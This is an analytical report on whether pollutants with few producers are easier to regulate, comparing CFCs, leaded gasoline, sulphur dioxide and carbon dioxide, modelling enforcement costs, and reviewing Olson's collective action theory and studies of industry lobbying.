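# Concentrated producers, diffuse emitters and whether pollution can be regulated

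## What concentrated and diffuse mean, and where four pollutants stood

Pollution control has a mixed record. Almost all countries have stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, and filling stations no longer sell leaded gasoline for ordinary cars. Coal power stations in North America and Europe release far less of the sulphur that causes acid rain than they did in 1980. But emissions of carbon dioxide, the main gas behind global warming, have risen because the world burns much more coal, oil and gas than it did in 1992, when governments first agreed by treaty to address the problem.

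According to a popular explanation, a government can regulate a pollutant when it has a few firms to deal with, and struggles when it has to change what everybody does. A handful of chemical companies made CFCs and lead additives, and a few hundred coal plants released most of the sulphur, but billions of people burn fuel. The same logic would make AI look fairly easy to regulate, because a few companies train the most capable models, on chips from a few suppliers.

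The claim usually comes up in comparisons of the ozone layer with the climate. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), a post on an environmental law blog, covers most of the usual points. The few firms that made ozone-depleting chemicals already had substitutes on the way, and the chemicals had only a few modest uses, whereas fossil fuels are used throughout transport, farming, industry and heating. But the post puts most weight on the interests of states. The rich, high-latitude countries that emitted the ozone-depleting gases also expected to suffer from the damage. The availability of substitutes and the interests of states are therefore rival explanations to the number of firms.

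An earlier problem is that the comparison counts the companies that made CFCs but, for carbon dioxide, counts the people who burn the fuel.

### Counting at a stage

A supply chain is the series of firms and people that handle a product. Each stage is a step where one group does one job, such as making a chemical, putting it into refrigerators, selling the refrigerators or keeping food cold in them. The point of regulation is the stage whose firms or people must comply with the law. Upstream regulation applies to those who make or import a product, while downstream regulation applies to those who use it or release the pollutant.

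"Concentrated producers" here are a few firms that make nearly all of a product, and "diffuse emitters" are a very large number of people or firms that each release a small share of the pollution. A single supply chain can have both, as the one for CFCs did.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to choose which stage of that chain to regulate when it drafted its CFC limits, published in the Federal Register's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). It could have written equipment rules or banned particular uses, which would have reached many thousands of small firms. It could have given quotas to the roughly 10,000 firms that bought directly from the producers. It preferred to give them to producers and importers, citing their small number, which it expected to be no more than 15 to 20. Users would then never have to handle quotas. The number of firms a government has to regulate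 may therefore vary widely with the stage it chooses.

Even at one stage, counts of firms can differ. EPA believed in 1987 that seven firms made the chemicals in the United States. A year later, *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition agency, reported five domestic producers and several foreign ones. EPA's seven probably included makers of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. In the FTC staff's table of CFC quotas, the five domestic producers had about 96% of the total and eight foreign suppliers had the rest. DuPont had 46% and Allied-Signal 24%.

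A count of firms also hides how unequal they are. Competition agencies therefore use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure. FTC staff calculated an index of 2,958 for CFCs, equivalent to 3.4 equal firms. By this measure, the industry that made lead additives for American gasoline was almost equally concentrated in 1974. Its four companies (DuPont with 38.4%, Ethyl 33.5%, PPG 16.2% and Nalco 11.8%) had an index of about 3,000, equivalent to 3.3 equal firms.

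How concentrated an industry is also depends on whether it is measured nationally or globally. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity but less than a quarter of the world's. CFCs cost a lot to transport relative to their price, so firms produced them close to large markets. Every count below is for the United States.

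| Pollutant | Makers of the product | Firms that process or sell it | Final users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 5 domestic producers and 8 foreign suppliers (1988) | About 10,000 direct buyers, halon buyers included (1987) | Over 140 million vehicle air conditioners and 160 million home refrigerators (1994) |
| Tetraethyl lead and related additives | 4 producers (1974–79) | 268 refineries (1973), 324 (1981) | Over 100 million motor vehicles (1974) |
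| Sulphur dioxide from coal plants | Roughly 3,000 coal mines (1990) | 110 power plants in the first phase of the acid rain law (1990) | Over 100 million electricity accounts (1990) |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | Thousands of coal, oil and gas producers (1990) | For oil, 324 refineries (1981) | Over 140 million vehicles (1994), besides homes, factories and power plants |

The figures for coal mines, fuel producers, electricity accounts and vehicles in 1974 are order-of-magnitude estimates. The CFC entries in the last column come from the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs* and count machines rather than households, since one household may own several. Vehicles with air conditioners also emitted carbon dioxide, so the number of vehicle air conditioners is also the minimum number of vehicles that emitted carbon dioxide in 1994.

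All four pollutants have a hundred million or more users at the end of the chain, so the last column does not distinguish the three that governments cut from the one they did not. The stage with the fewest actors also differs by pollutant. For CFCs and lead it is the maker, while for sulphur it is the power plant in the middle of the chain, since mines far outnumber plants.

The refineries that blended lead into gasoline also made the gasoline whose carbon ends up in the air, so by a count of refineries, carbon dioxide from oil is no more diffuse than lead. But regulating the two requires very different changes from refiners, who could go on selling gasoline without lead but cannot make it without carbon.

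### What each pollutant does and when limits came

General Motors laboratories developed CFCs in the 1920s. They were cheap and not poisonous, and their use spread from refrigeration to spray cans, metal cleaning and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. Chlorine is a catalyst, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules, and the loss of ozone lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, EPA later estimated that unchecked depletion could cause 178 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born by 2075. In March 1978 three federal agencies set the first binding American limit, banning CFC propellants from all but essential spray cans. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries signed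 in September 1987, led EPA to plan a freeze at 1986 levels, then cuts to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. Governments later tightened the schedule, and American production had to stop by the end of 1995.

Refiners began adding lead compounds to gasoline in the 1920s as the cheapest way to prevent engine knock, which is fuel igniting too early in the cylinder. These compounds are toxic. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, describe the evidence that linked lead from exhausts to lower IQ in children and higher blood pressure in adults. Lead also ruined catalytic converters, which clean other pollutants out of exhaust gas, so EPA required unleaded fuel for new cars with converters from the 1975 model year. Limits on the lead content of gasoline as a whole took effect in October 1979. From 1982 the limit applied only to leaded gasoline. It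 started at 1.1 grams a gallon and fell to 0.5 grams during 1985 and 0.1 grams in 1986. A ban followed in 1996.

Sulphur occurs naturally in coal, whereas lead was an additive. Burning the coal turns the sulphur into sulphur dioxide, which forms acid in the air and comes down in rain and snow, often hundreds of kilometres away. The acid harms lakes and forests, and the fine particles that form with it harm the lungs. A plant can burn coal with less sulphur or install scrubbers, which remove the gas from the smoke. Federal limits on new American plants date from 1971. Older plants, which did most of the damage, had no national cap until the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. That law covered 110 large plants from 1995 and nearly all the others from 2000. It used allowances, which are tradable permits to emit a fixed quantity.

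Carbon dioxide forms whenever coal, oil or gas burns. It traps heat, and much of each year's emissions stays in the air for centuries, so the warming depends mainly on the total ever released. Unlike sulphur, carbon supplies much of the fuel's energy. The European Union has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005, and a number of countries tax carbon. The United States has never had an economy-wide cap on carbon dioxide.

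### What counts as regulated

In this report, a pollutant counts as "regulated" only if a government has adopted a binding rule, an authority enforces it, and emissions have fallen.

Adopting a rule is, by itself, weak evidence that a pollutant can be regulated. EPA scheduled its first limits on the average lead content of gasoline for 1975 but postponed them through a series of adjustments until 1979, so for four years no refinery had to meet them.

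Enforcement means checking for violations and penalizing them. Under EPA's CFC proposal, producers would report their output every month, and each kilogram above a firm's quota would be a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $25,000 a day.

The third condition is the hardest to judge, and the 1978 spray-can ban shows why. Spray cans had taken more than half of American CFC consumption in the mid-1970s, and the ban cut that use by about 95%, according to the Federal Register (1993). By the mid-1980s, however, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the reduction, as Maxwell and Briscoe note. In 1980, the United States had regulated spray cans but not CFCs as a whole. The condition therefore applies to a pollutant's total emissions, over a period long enough for growth in other uses to offset the cut.

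The limits on CFCs applied to production and to consumption, which EPA defined as production plus imports minus exports. Emissions come later, because a refrigerator may hold its gas for many years before it leaks or a mechanic vents it. When American production was about to end, cars and kitchens still contained CFCs.

A fall in emissions after a rule also doesn't prove that the rule caused it. Unleaded fuel went from 27.5% of the American gasoline market in 1977 to about 96% in 1991, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Refiners Scramble to Meet Reformulated Gasoline Mandate* (1992). Newell and Rogers attribute much of the decline in lead to new cars replacing old ones, which would have happened without any limit on lead content. But the new cars needed unleaded fuel because of another federal rule, so lead passes the test whichever rule contributed more.

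A rule that applies to only a few firms is cheaper to enforce but harder to adopt. An agency needs fewer inspectors and records to watch five producers than to watch 10,000 buyers, but five producers with a great deal to lose can organise against the rule more easily.

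## Why a rule on a few firms is cheaper to enforce

Part of the cost of enforcing a rule is the same however many parties it binds. An agency has to write the rule, build a database and train staff whether it regulates five firms or five million. The rest of the cost grows with the number of parties. Each one has to file reports, someone has to check them, and inspectors have to visit some of the parties every year. As a formula:

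C = F + n × (r + k + p × i)

C is the total yearly cost, F the fixed cost and n the number of regulated parties. For each party, r is the cost of preparing reports and k the cost of checking them. The last term is the cost of one inspection, i, multiplied by the share of parties the agency inspects each year, p.

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $2 million, r is $2,000, k is $1,000, and the agency inspects one party in ten each year at $20,000 a visit. Each party then adds $5,000 a year to the cost of enforcement.

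| Regulated parties | Yearly cost | Share of the cost that is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.03 million | 99% |
| 50 | $2.25 million | 89% |
| 10,000 | $52 million | 4% |
| 100 million | $500 billion | Almost none |

In this example, moving a rule from 10,000 buyers to 50 producers saves almost $50 million a year in enforcement costs. If the industry had 5 producers instead of 50, the saving would grow by only $225,000.

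Regulating fewer parties also allows closer supervision. The agency could inspect all 50 producers every year for a total of about $3.2 million, whereas inspecting all 10,000 buyers would bring the total to $232 million.

The formula assumes that the agency knows who the parties are, and finding them can take considerable work. In December 1987 EPA needed to know how much CFC each firm had made, imported or exported in 1986. It expected to hear from fewer than 30 firms, but it issued a formal rule in the Federal Register instead of writing letters, because letters might have missed some of them. Firms had good reason to report, since EPA planned to base their quotas on the answers and a firm that did not report could lose its claim to a quota.

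A large fine can also make up for a small chance of detection. EPA expected scarcity to raise the price of CFCs by at most $5.48 a kilogram, roughly what a producer would gain by making one kilogram over its limit. If courts imposed the maximum fine of $25,000, cheating would lose money on average even if EPA caught only one violation in 4,500. With a fine of $250, EPA would have to catch about one in 46.

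### The CFC quotas

Under the version of the rule EPA favoured in 1987, CFC producers would keep daily records of their output and of every raw material used, such as carbon tetrachloride and hydrofluoric acid, and would continuously record the temperature and pressure in the reactor. EPA could use these figures to calculate how much CFC a plant should have made and compare the result with its reported output. Sales records would give EPA another check, and it planned to compare import reports with customs data. If a producer's records were missing, EPA could assume that the plant had run at full capacity.

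EPA did not expect the daily records to burden manufacturers much, since they already logged production every shift. According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992), the final 1988 rule required quarterly instead of monthly reports.

Firms could trade their quotas, and these trades were also easy to supervise because there were few firms. A sale took effect only after EPA had checked its records to confirm that the seller owned the quota it was selling.

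The rule affected users by making CFCs scarce and expensive. Firms that could cheaply switch or recycle would do so, and the others would pay more. EPA acknowledged that some firms might not respond this way. CFCs are a tiny part of the cost of a computer, so an electronics firm might pay the higher price and ignore cheap ways of using less. In EPA's model, the costs to society up to 2000 came to $689 million if users responded promptly and $1.85 billion if many of them were slow. In both cases total production would stay within the limit. EPA could therefore be confident of the quantity without knowing anything about individual users, but it had less control over what the reduction would cost them.

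The main alternative was engineering controls, under which EPA would decide what equipment or practices each industry had to adopt. FTC staff used estimates from EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) to compare firms' administrative costs under engineering controls and under economic incentives (quotas, auctions or fees). Engineering controls would cost firms $227 million in the initial phase and $122 million in each later year. Economic incentives would cost them $1.0 million to $1.9 million at the start and $1.0 million to $23.6 million a year afterwards. These figures exclude the government's enforcement costs.

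FTC staff blamed the gap on "the large number of producer and user facilities involved", but engineering controls also demanded more of each facility. Each one would have to write a compliance plan, run performance tests and submit samples, all of which EPA staff would have to review. Under an incentive scheme, a firm would mostly just have to report quantities.

The wide range of costs for incentive schemes helps separate the two effects. FTC staff wrote that the cost depended on the scheme, but they did not match the figures to particular schemes. The top of the range plausibly reflects the quotas for direct buyers that EPA had considered in 1987. The calculation below assumes that it does, and that the bottom reflects a scheme for about 20 producers and importers.

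| Rule | Parties | Firms' yearly cost | Cost per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas for producers and importers | 20 | $1.0 million | $50,000 |
| Quotas for direct buyers | 10,000 | $23.6 million | $2,360 |
| Engineering controls | At least 10,000 | $122 million | At most $12,200 |

On these assumptions, giving quotas to buyers instead of producers multiplies the cost by about 24, and replacing the buyers' quotas with engineering controls multiplies it by another five. The switch to engineering controls accounts for $98 million of the $121 million gap, but only because so many firms would have to do the extra paperwork. At $12,200 each, engineering controls on 20 firms would cost about $244,000 a year. Because the two effects multiply each other, neither has a fixed share of the gap.

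EPA's figures for 1985 add up to about 320 million kilograms of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. Spread over that quantity, engineering controls would have cost firms about 38 cents a kilogram to administer, and quotas for buyers about 7 cents. Both are small compared with the price rise of several dollars that EPA expected. The United States could probably have afforded to regulate CFC users if it had needed to. The small number of producers explains why EPA chose to regulate them, but it is weaker evidence that CFCs could be regulated only because there were few producers.

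EPA had other reasons for its choice. Fees or engineering controls alone could not guarantee that the country would stay within the treaty limit. Too many firms might pay the fee, or uncontrolled uses might grow, as they had after the 1978 spray-can ban. EPA also doubted that it had the legal power to charge large fees or hold auctions.

EPA could limit producers' output without giving them the quotas for free. In the RAND report *Allocating Chlorofluorocarbon Permits*, Palmer compared selling permits with giving them to various groups. The choice involved trade-offs between administrative cost, economic efficiency and the distribution of the burden. Free quotas for producers were simple to run, but EPA officials thought they could add $7.2 billion to producers' profits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*.

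### When a rule can move upstream

An upstream rule works only if limiting the product also limits the pollution. For that, the quantity produced must closely predict emissions, and the activity must not be able to continue easily outside the firms that the rule binds.

CFCs mostly meet the requirement that output predicts emissions. They are so stable that almost everything a factory makes eventually reaches the air, unless someone deliberately destroys it or turns it into another chemical. EPA had to make allowance for the exceptions:

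- Factories use up some of the regulated chemicals in making other products, so EPA exempted this production. The 1992 rule required firms that convert carbon tetrachloride in this way to keep records and report.
- A firm could get back an allowance for CFCs that it exported, but only after proving that the shipment had arrived abroad.
- The treaty allowed countries to subtract CFCs that they destroyed. In 1987 its members had not yet approved any method of destruction, so EPA gave no credit for it.

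Each exception brings more paperwork and sometimes more firms, so an upstream rule becomes more expensive as its exceptions multiply.

Old refrigerators and cars keep leaking CFCs after production stops, and in 1990 Congress added rules to limit these downstream emissions (Garrett and Winner 1992, *Stratospheric Ozone Protection*). From July 1992 nobody servicing or scrapping an appliance could knowingly release the refrigerant, and only certified personnel could service car air conditioners. Even then, Congress placed the duty on repairers rather than on the owners of more than 100 million machines. EPA had noticed in 1987 that many owners recharged their own car air conditioners from small cans, which left workshops no chance to recover the gas.

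To prevent a bypass, EPA had to anticipate where production might go. The limit on consumption already covered imports, and the treaty banned imports from countries that neither joined nor complied. EPA also included CFC-114 and CFC-115, which hardly anyone used, because users could otherwise have switched to them. At first the limit applied only to bulk chemicals, so it did not count the CFC-12 inside an imported refrigerator. The treaty left imported products for a later decision. Illegal production of CFC-11 in the 2010s showed that a bypass can also appear long after a rule has succeeded.

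Sulphur does not meet the first requirement. Burning a tonne of coal with 2% sulphur forms about 40 kilograms of sulphur dioxide. A plant without a scrubber releases nearly all of that, while a plant with a scrubber that removes 95% releases about 2 kilograms. The same coal can cause about twenty times as much pollution at one plant as at another, but a tax on sulphur at the mine would charge both plants equally. It would give plants a reason to buy low-sulphur coal but no reason to install scrubbers. The government could refund the tax to plants with scrubbers, but it would have to measure chimney emissions to calculate the refund.

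Congress therefore regulated emissions at the chimney in 1990. Nearly every coal-burning unit (a boiler and its equipment) had to have a continuous emission monitor. One instrument in the chimney measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide and another measures the flow of gas, and multiplying the two measurements gives the mass released each hour. The plant sends the hourly figures to EPA electronically every quarter. Operators calibrate the instruments daily, and testers periodically compare them with a separate set. If a monitor breaks down, the plant must fill the gap with estimates that become less favourable to it as the gaps grow longer or more frequent. The CFC rule treated missing records in much the same way, so under either rule a firm gains nothing by losing its data.

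In the mid-1990s each monitor cost very roughly $120,000 a year to own and run. The programme covered 445 units in 1995, its first year, so monitoring cost about $55 million. Those units released more than 5 million tons of sulphur dioxide that year, so monitoring cost only about $10 a ton. A monitor is affordable for a coal unit because the unit emits thousands of tons a year, but not for a car that emits a few kilograms of a pollutant. The number of parties therefore matters less than the formula implies when each one emits a lot of pollution.

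Every unit held enough allowances for its emissions in 1995, and violations have been rare since. A plant that falls short owes a fixed fine for each excess ton, originally $2,000, and also loses allowances from the following year. An allowance cost less than $200 in the mid-1990s, so hardly any plant had a reason to cheat. Emissions from participating plants fell from almost 16 million tons in 1990 to less than 1 million a year in the early 2020s, though much of the later decline came from other regulations and cheap natural gas. Still, the programme grew to cover more than 2,000 units, which suggests that an agency can police a few thousand large emitters very well if it can measure each one automatically.

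### Carmakers and drivers

The Clean Air Act of 1970 dealt with car exhaust in two ways, with very different results. It required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars 90% by the 1975 model year. It also required states to meet air quality standards, which in the most polluted cities meant getting people to drive less.

The rule on carmakers applied to only a few firms. Four American companies made most of the cars sold in the United States in 1970, when the country had about 111 million licensed drivers. A carmaker cannot legally sell a model until EPA has certified it. The company tests prototypes, and EPA repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory. EPA can later test cars already on the road and order a recall. One approved design determines the equipment in hundreds of thousands of vehicles.

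The industry resisted, and Congress and EPA postponed the deadlines several times, so the full cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide arrived only in the early 1980s. According to EPA, new cars are now about 99% cleaner than 1970 models for the common pollutants. Americans drive about three times as far as they did in 1970, roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, yet carbon monoxide from road vehicles has fallen by about 90%.

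EPA had less success regulating drivers. In January 1973, under a court order, it proposed rationing gasoline in Los Angeles, which would have removed most of the city's summer traffic. Later that year it issued plans for Los Angeles and many other cities that included parking surcharges, limits on parking spaces, and lanes reserved for buses and carpools. EPA could not enforce these measures on millions of drivers by itself, so it ordered the states to do it. In 1974 Congress barred EPA from imposing parking surcharges, and in 1975 federal appeals courts largely sided with several states that had sued over the orders. By the late 1970s EPA had dropped or weakened most of the restrictions on driving.

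The comparison between carmakers and drivers supports the idea that a few firms are easier to regulate, but the two cases differed in more than the number of parties regulated. Drivers were also voters, and the plans required them to drive less in cities that offered few other ways to travel. The carmakers could fit a catalytic converter and go on selling cars. Enforcement costs were part of the problem, since EPA depended on state officials who didn't want the job, but the plans might well have failed even if they had been cheap to enforce.

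Emissions inspections are one rule on car owners that has lasted, and roughly 30 states require them in at least some areas. States already register every car, so they can refuse to renew the registration of one that has not passed. Inspections burden millions of people, but the state does not need to find those people or build a new system of penalties.

The rule on carmakers has also had failures. Volkswagen sold almost 600,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that recognised the official test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The deception began with the 2009 model year, and Volkswagen admitted it only in September 2015, after university researchers had tested cars on the road. When an agency relies on one test for a whole model, one successful deception affects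 every car of that model. Owners can also remove emission controls themselves. EPA estimated in 2020 that people had done this to more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade.

### Pipes and farm runoff

The Clean Water Act of 1972 makes it illegal to discharge pollution from a pipe, ditch or other distinct outlet into protected waters without a permit. A permit limits what a factory or sewage works may release, and the holder has to sample its own discharge and report the results regularly. The law doesn't require permits for fertiliser and manure that rain washes off fields. Congress explicitly exempted drainage from irrigated fields in 1977 and stormwater from farms in 1987. Large livestock operations can need permits, but only about 30% of the roughly 21,000 largest ones have them. For most other farms, the federal government pays for voluntary measures through grants to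 the states, which total less than $200 million a year.

This difference seems to come less from the number of parties than from the cost of checking each one. Several hundred thousand facilities hold permits, counting construction sites and other sources of stormwater, and the United States had 1.9 million farms in 2022. That is a far smaller gap than the one between four carmakers and 111 million drivers. An inspector can take a sample at the end of a pipe, but nitrogen leaves a field through the soil and in many small streams, mostly after heavy rain, and by the time anyone can measure it in a river it has mixed with runoff from other farms. In the formula, k and i are low for a pipe and very high for a field. Farmers also have considerable political influence, which probably accounts for part of the exemption.

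Even when pollution comes from pipes, policing so many facilities strains the agencies. In 2018, about one in five facilities with individual permits was in serious violation, often for failing to send in reports. EPA made reducing these violations a priority, and by 2022 the share had fallen below 10%.

The Clean Water Act has greatly reduced pollution from sewage works and factories, but farm runoff remains a major problem. Of the river miles that states have assessed, they classify about half as too polluted for at least one intended use, and agriculture is the leading cause. Farms also supply most of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the Mississippi carries to the Gulf of Mexico, where these nutrients feed algae. When the algae die, their decay uses up the oxygen near the seabed. The area with too little oxygen for most marine life covered about 6,700 square miles in the summer of 2024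 and 4,400 in 2025. The official target is less than 1,900 by 2035.

In 2023 only 16 companies in the United States made ammonia, the basis of nearly all nitrogen fertiliser. A quota on them would be cheap to enforce but a poor substitute for a limit on farm runoff. Crops take up very roughly half of the nitrogen that farmers apply, and how much of the rest reaches a river depends on the soil, the weather and the timing. A farmer who spreads fertiliser just before a storm may lose far more nitrogen than a neighbour who buys the same amount but applies it when the crop needs it and plants a cover crop in winter. Farmers could also switch to manure, which the quota would not cover.

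## Why a few firms should also fight a rule better: Olson's theory and its tests

Cheap enforcement only helps if the rule passes, and the firms that are easiest to police may also be the best at blocking it. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people who share an interest often do nothing about it, because each would benefit from a campaign whether or not they helped pay for it. Small groups overcome this problem more easily than large ones.

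Others had seen part of this before Olson. Decades earlier, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto imagined a measure that took one franc from each of a thousand people and gave the thousand francs to one person. That person would work hard for it, and the thousand would barely resist. As Giberson notes in *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs*, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described a similar imbalance in a 1935 book on American tariffs. Olson started a step earlier, with the question of why anyone in a group pays for its lobbying at all.

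### When one firm will pay for everyone

Suppose that blocking a rule would cost $5 million in lobbying, advertising and legal fees, and would save an industry $100 million. The saving is a collective good, since every firm escapes the rule whether or not it contributed. A firm that ran the whole campaign would bear the full $5 million but receive only its own part of the saving. It comes out ahead only if

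F × V > C

where V is the industry's total gain, F is the firm's fraction of that gain and C is the cost of the campaign. Here C is 5% of V, so a firm will pay alone only if it gets more than 5% of the gain.

| Equal firms | Gain per firm | Will one firm pay alone? | Fewest firms that could split the cost and all gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 million | Yes | 1 |
| 19 | $5.3 million | Yes | 1 |
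| 50 | $2 million | No | 3 |
| 1,000 | $0.1 million | No | 51 |

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost, as in the industry with five firms. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains that much, but there are few enough members to notice when one doesn't pay. The 50 firms, an intermediate group, might manage a campaign if three or more of them reached an agreement. A "latent" group is so large that no one notices whether any one member pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a small subgroup may gain even if only its own members pay. Among the thousand firms, 51 could share the cost and each come out slightly ahead, but every firm would rather be one of the 949 that pay nothing.

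All four makers of lead additives had more than 5% of the American market in 1974. At least two CFC producers, DuPont and Allied-Signal, did in 1988. If gains were proportional to market share, each of these firms would have been willing to pay for the campaign in the example by itself.

Campaigns can usually be larger or smaller, however, and Olson expected even small groups to spend too little. Suppose that spending x million dollars saves an industry 20√x million dollars. The industry does best by spending $100 million, which saves $200 million. If five equal firms share the savings, a firm that paid alone would stop at $4 million, because beyond that point each extra dollar brings it less than a dollar. The other four would then have no reason to add anything, so total spending would be a twenty-fifth of what is best for the industry. With a thousand equal firms, it would be about $100.

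Inequality between firms helps them fight a rule. If the largest firm gets 46% of the gain, as DuPont's share of the CFC quotas would suggest, it would spend about $21 million. A firm with 24% would spend almost $6 million if it acted alone, but it would add nothing to the $21 million. The largest firm would pay for everything while the others received 54% of the gain for free, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

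Large groups do organise, and much of Olson's book explains how. Some can compel people to pay, as a union does when everyone in a workplace has to join. Others offer selective incentives, which are benefits that only members receive. One of his examples was the American Farm Bureau Federation. Farmers joined for its technical advice and insurance, and the organisation could then lobby as a by-product. This may partly explain why almost two million farms have more influence over water pollution law than their number would suggest.

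F × V is the firm's own gain in dollars, so a larger number of firms weakens the incentive only when it splits the same total into smaller pieces. Suppose 995 small firms that gain $0.1 million each join the five that gain $20 million each. Each large firm's share of the total falls from 20% to about 10%, but its gain is still $20 million, so it would still pay for the campaign. Whether anyone pays depends on how much the biggest firms have at stake. This matters for the tests because an industry with many firms may include some very big ones.

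### Concentrated polluters and scattered victims

Olson's theory implies that pollution should be hardest to regulate when the polluters are few and the victims scattered, which counts against the claim that pollutants with few producers are easy to regulate. Suppose a rule would cost five firms $100 million in total and bring health benefits worth $500 million to 250 million people. Each firm would save $20 million by defeating the rule, while each person would gain $2 if it passed. A person with $2 at stake has little reason to read about the rule, let alone donate money or travel to a hearing. On Olson's theory, the firms would organise and the public would not, so the rule might fail even though its benefits were five times its costs.

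The theory also implies that diffuse emitters should be poor at resisting rules. If a measure costs each of 100 million drivers $50 a year, none of them gains by paying for a campaign against it. Yet Congress blocked EPA's parking surcharges without drivers having to organise much, because its members could guess how voters would react. Olson's theory explains who pays for political pressure, but it explains much less about measures so unpopular that politicians avoid them without any lobbying.

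By the same reasoning, the United States should have very little environmental law. The law professor Richard Revesz wrote in 1997 that the logic of collective action makes it hard to explain why any federal environmental regulation exists. Schroeder quotes him in the 1998 article *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* and points out that Congress passed four major environmental statutes between 1969 and 1973, including the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the water pollution law of 1972. Both imposed large costs on industry. Olson published a second edition of his book in 1971, in the middle of this period, and did not mention the statutes in his new postscript.

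Schroeder attributes one response to the law professor Daniel Farber, among others: the country went through a "republican moment", when many citizens took part in politics and argued about the common good instead of their own interests. Schroeder thought legal scholars had dismissed Olson too quickly. Olson had only said that, other things being equal, small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small stakes. An environmental group can attract members with a magazine or guided hikes, and a single wealthy donor can get it started.

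The objection is fair, but it only explains why environmental groups might form. Schroeder acknowledged that he had not explained why the opposing industries, which the theory expected to be strong, failed to stop the laws. The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an answer that gives a larger role to politicians who take up a popular cause.

Olson's assumption about people may also be too strong. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, wrote that his argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". In laboratory games where players can keep their money or put it into a common pool that benefits everyone, most players contribute something, typically about half their money in a single round. Contributions usually decline when the game is repeated, so the experiments support free riding as a tendency more than as a rule.

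A theory that applies only when other things are equal is hard to refute with individual cases, because cases always differ in other ways. Political scientists and economists have therefore compared many industries at once and tried to control for those differences.

### Whether concentrated industries lobby more

*The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (Hansen, Mitchell and Drope, 2005) is one of the more thorough American tests. It covers 1,167 firms, the 1,000 largest American companies plus the largest foreign investors in the country, during the 1999–2000 election cycle. It records whether each firm lobbied the federal government, whether it had a political action committee (a fund that gives to candidates) and whether it gave "soft money", the unlimited donations to political parties that Congress banned in 2002. About two-thirds of the firms did at least one of these.

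They tried eight measures of market structure, including the combined share of the four largest firms, the number of firms and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. None had a statistically significant effect on whether a firm lobbied or gave soft money. Three significantly affected whether it had a political action committee, but in the opposite direction to Olson's prediction, as firms in less concentrated industries were more likely to have one. Firms with higher revenue were much more likely to be politically active. Including revenue in the analysis could have hidden an effect of concentration, since concentrated industries tend to have big firms, but removing it from the analysis of the committees did not make concentration matter.

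Earlier American studies had done little better. Hansen and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen and found none with consistently significant results for individual firms. The most interesting exception was by Grier, Munger and Roberts, who found that political giving rises with concentration until the four largest firms have about 45% of the market, then falls. They suggested that firms in very concentrated industries control their markets well enough not to need the government's help. That explanation fits tariffs and subsidies better than pollution rules, since a dominant firm may be able to pass on the cost of a pollution rule but can't avoid the rule itself. Hansen and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in 32 statistical models and found it in two, both for soft money.

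These tests depend on putting each firm in the right industry, which is difficult for large companies that sell many products. The four-firm share based on Census Bureau industries had a correlation of only 0.24 with the share based on Standard & Poor's categories. Almost any classification would put DuPont among hundreds of chemical companies, although it had only four domestic rivals in CFCs. The tests could therefore miss an effect of concentration that appears only in fights over a single product, which pollution rules often cause.

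Barber, Pierskalla and Weschle (2014), in *Lobbying and the collective action problem*, extended the test beyond the United States, using World Bank surveys of 29,000 to 48,000 firms in 52 to 74 countries, depending on the question. Interviewers asked managers whether their firm had lobbied the government in the past two years and whether it belonged to a business association or chamber of commerce. The share of firms that had lobbied ranged from 3% in Germany to 44% in Zambia. Barber and colleagues calculated a concentration index for each industry in each country, then compared firms while controlling for size, age and other characteristics.

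Concentration had no significant effect on either answer in the main models. The estimate for lobbying was slightly positive. Taken at face value, it implies that a shift from a perfectly dispersed industry to a monopoly would raise the odds that a firm lobbied by about 19%, roughly as much as doubling its number of employees would. At the top of the range of uncertainty, the increase would be about 60%. But the differences in concentration between real industries are much smaller than the gap between perfect dispersion and monopoly. For a shift from ten equal firms to about three, even the top of the range implies only about 10% higher odds.

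Results like these can depend on which control variables a researcher includes, so Barber and colleagues ran every combination of their optional controls, more than 4,000 in one version of the analysis. Almost none gave a significant effect of concentration on lobbying. In the few significant results for association membership, firms in concentrated industries were less likely to join.

This is strong evidence against a large general effect, but the survey has limits. It divides the economy into about 15 broad industries, one of which covers all chemicals. It also records only whether a firm lobbied, so a company that sent one letter to a minister might give the same answer as one that spent millions. A firm that lobbied for a contract would also say yes, although free riding is not an issue when only one firm can benefit.

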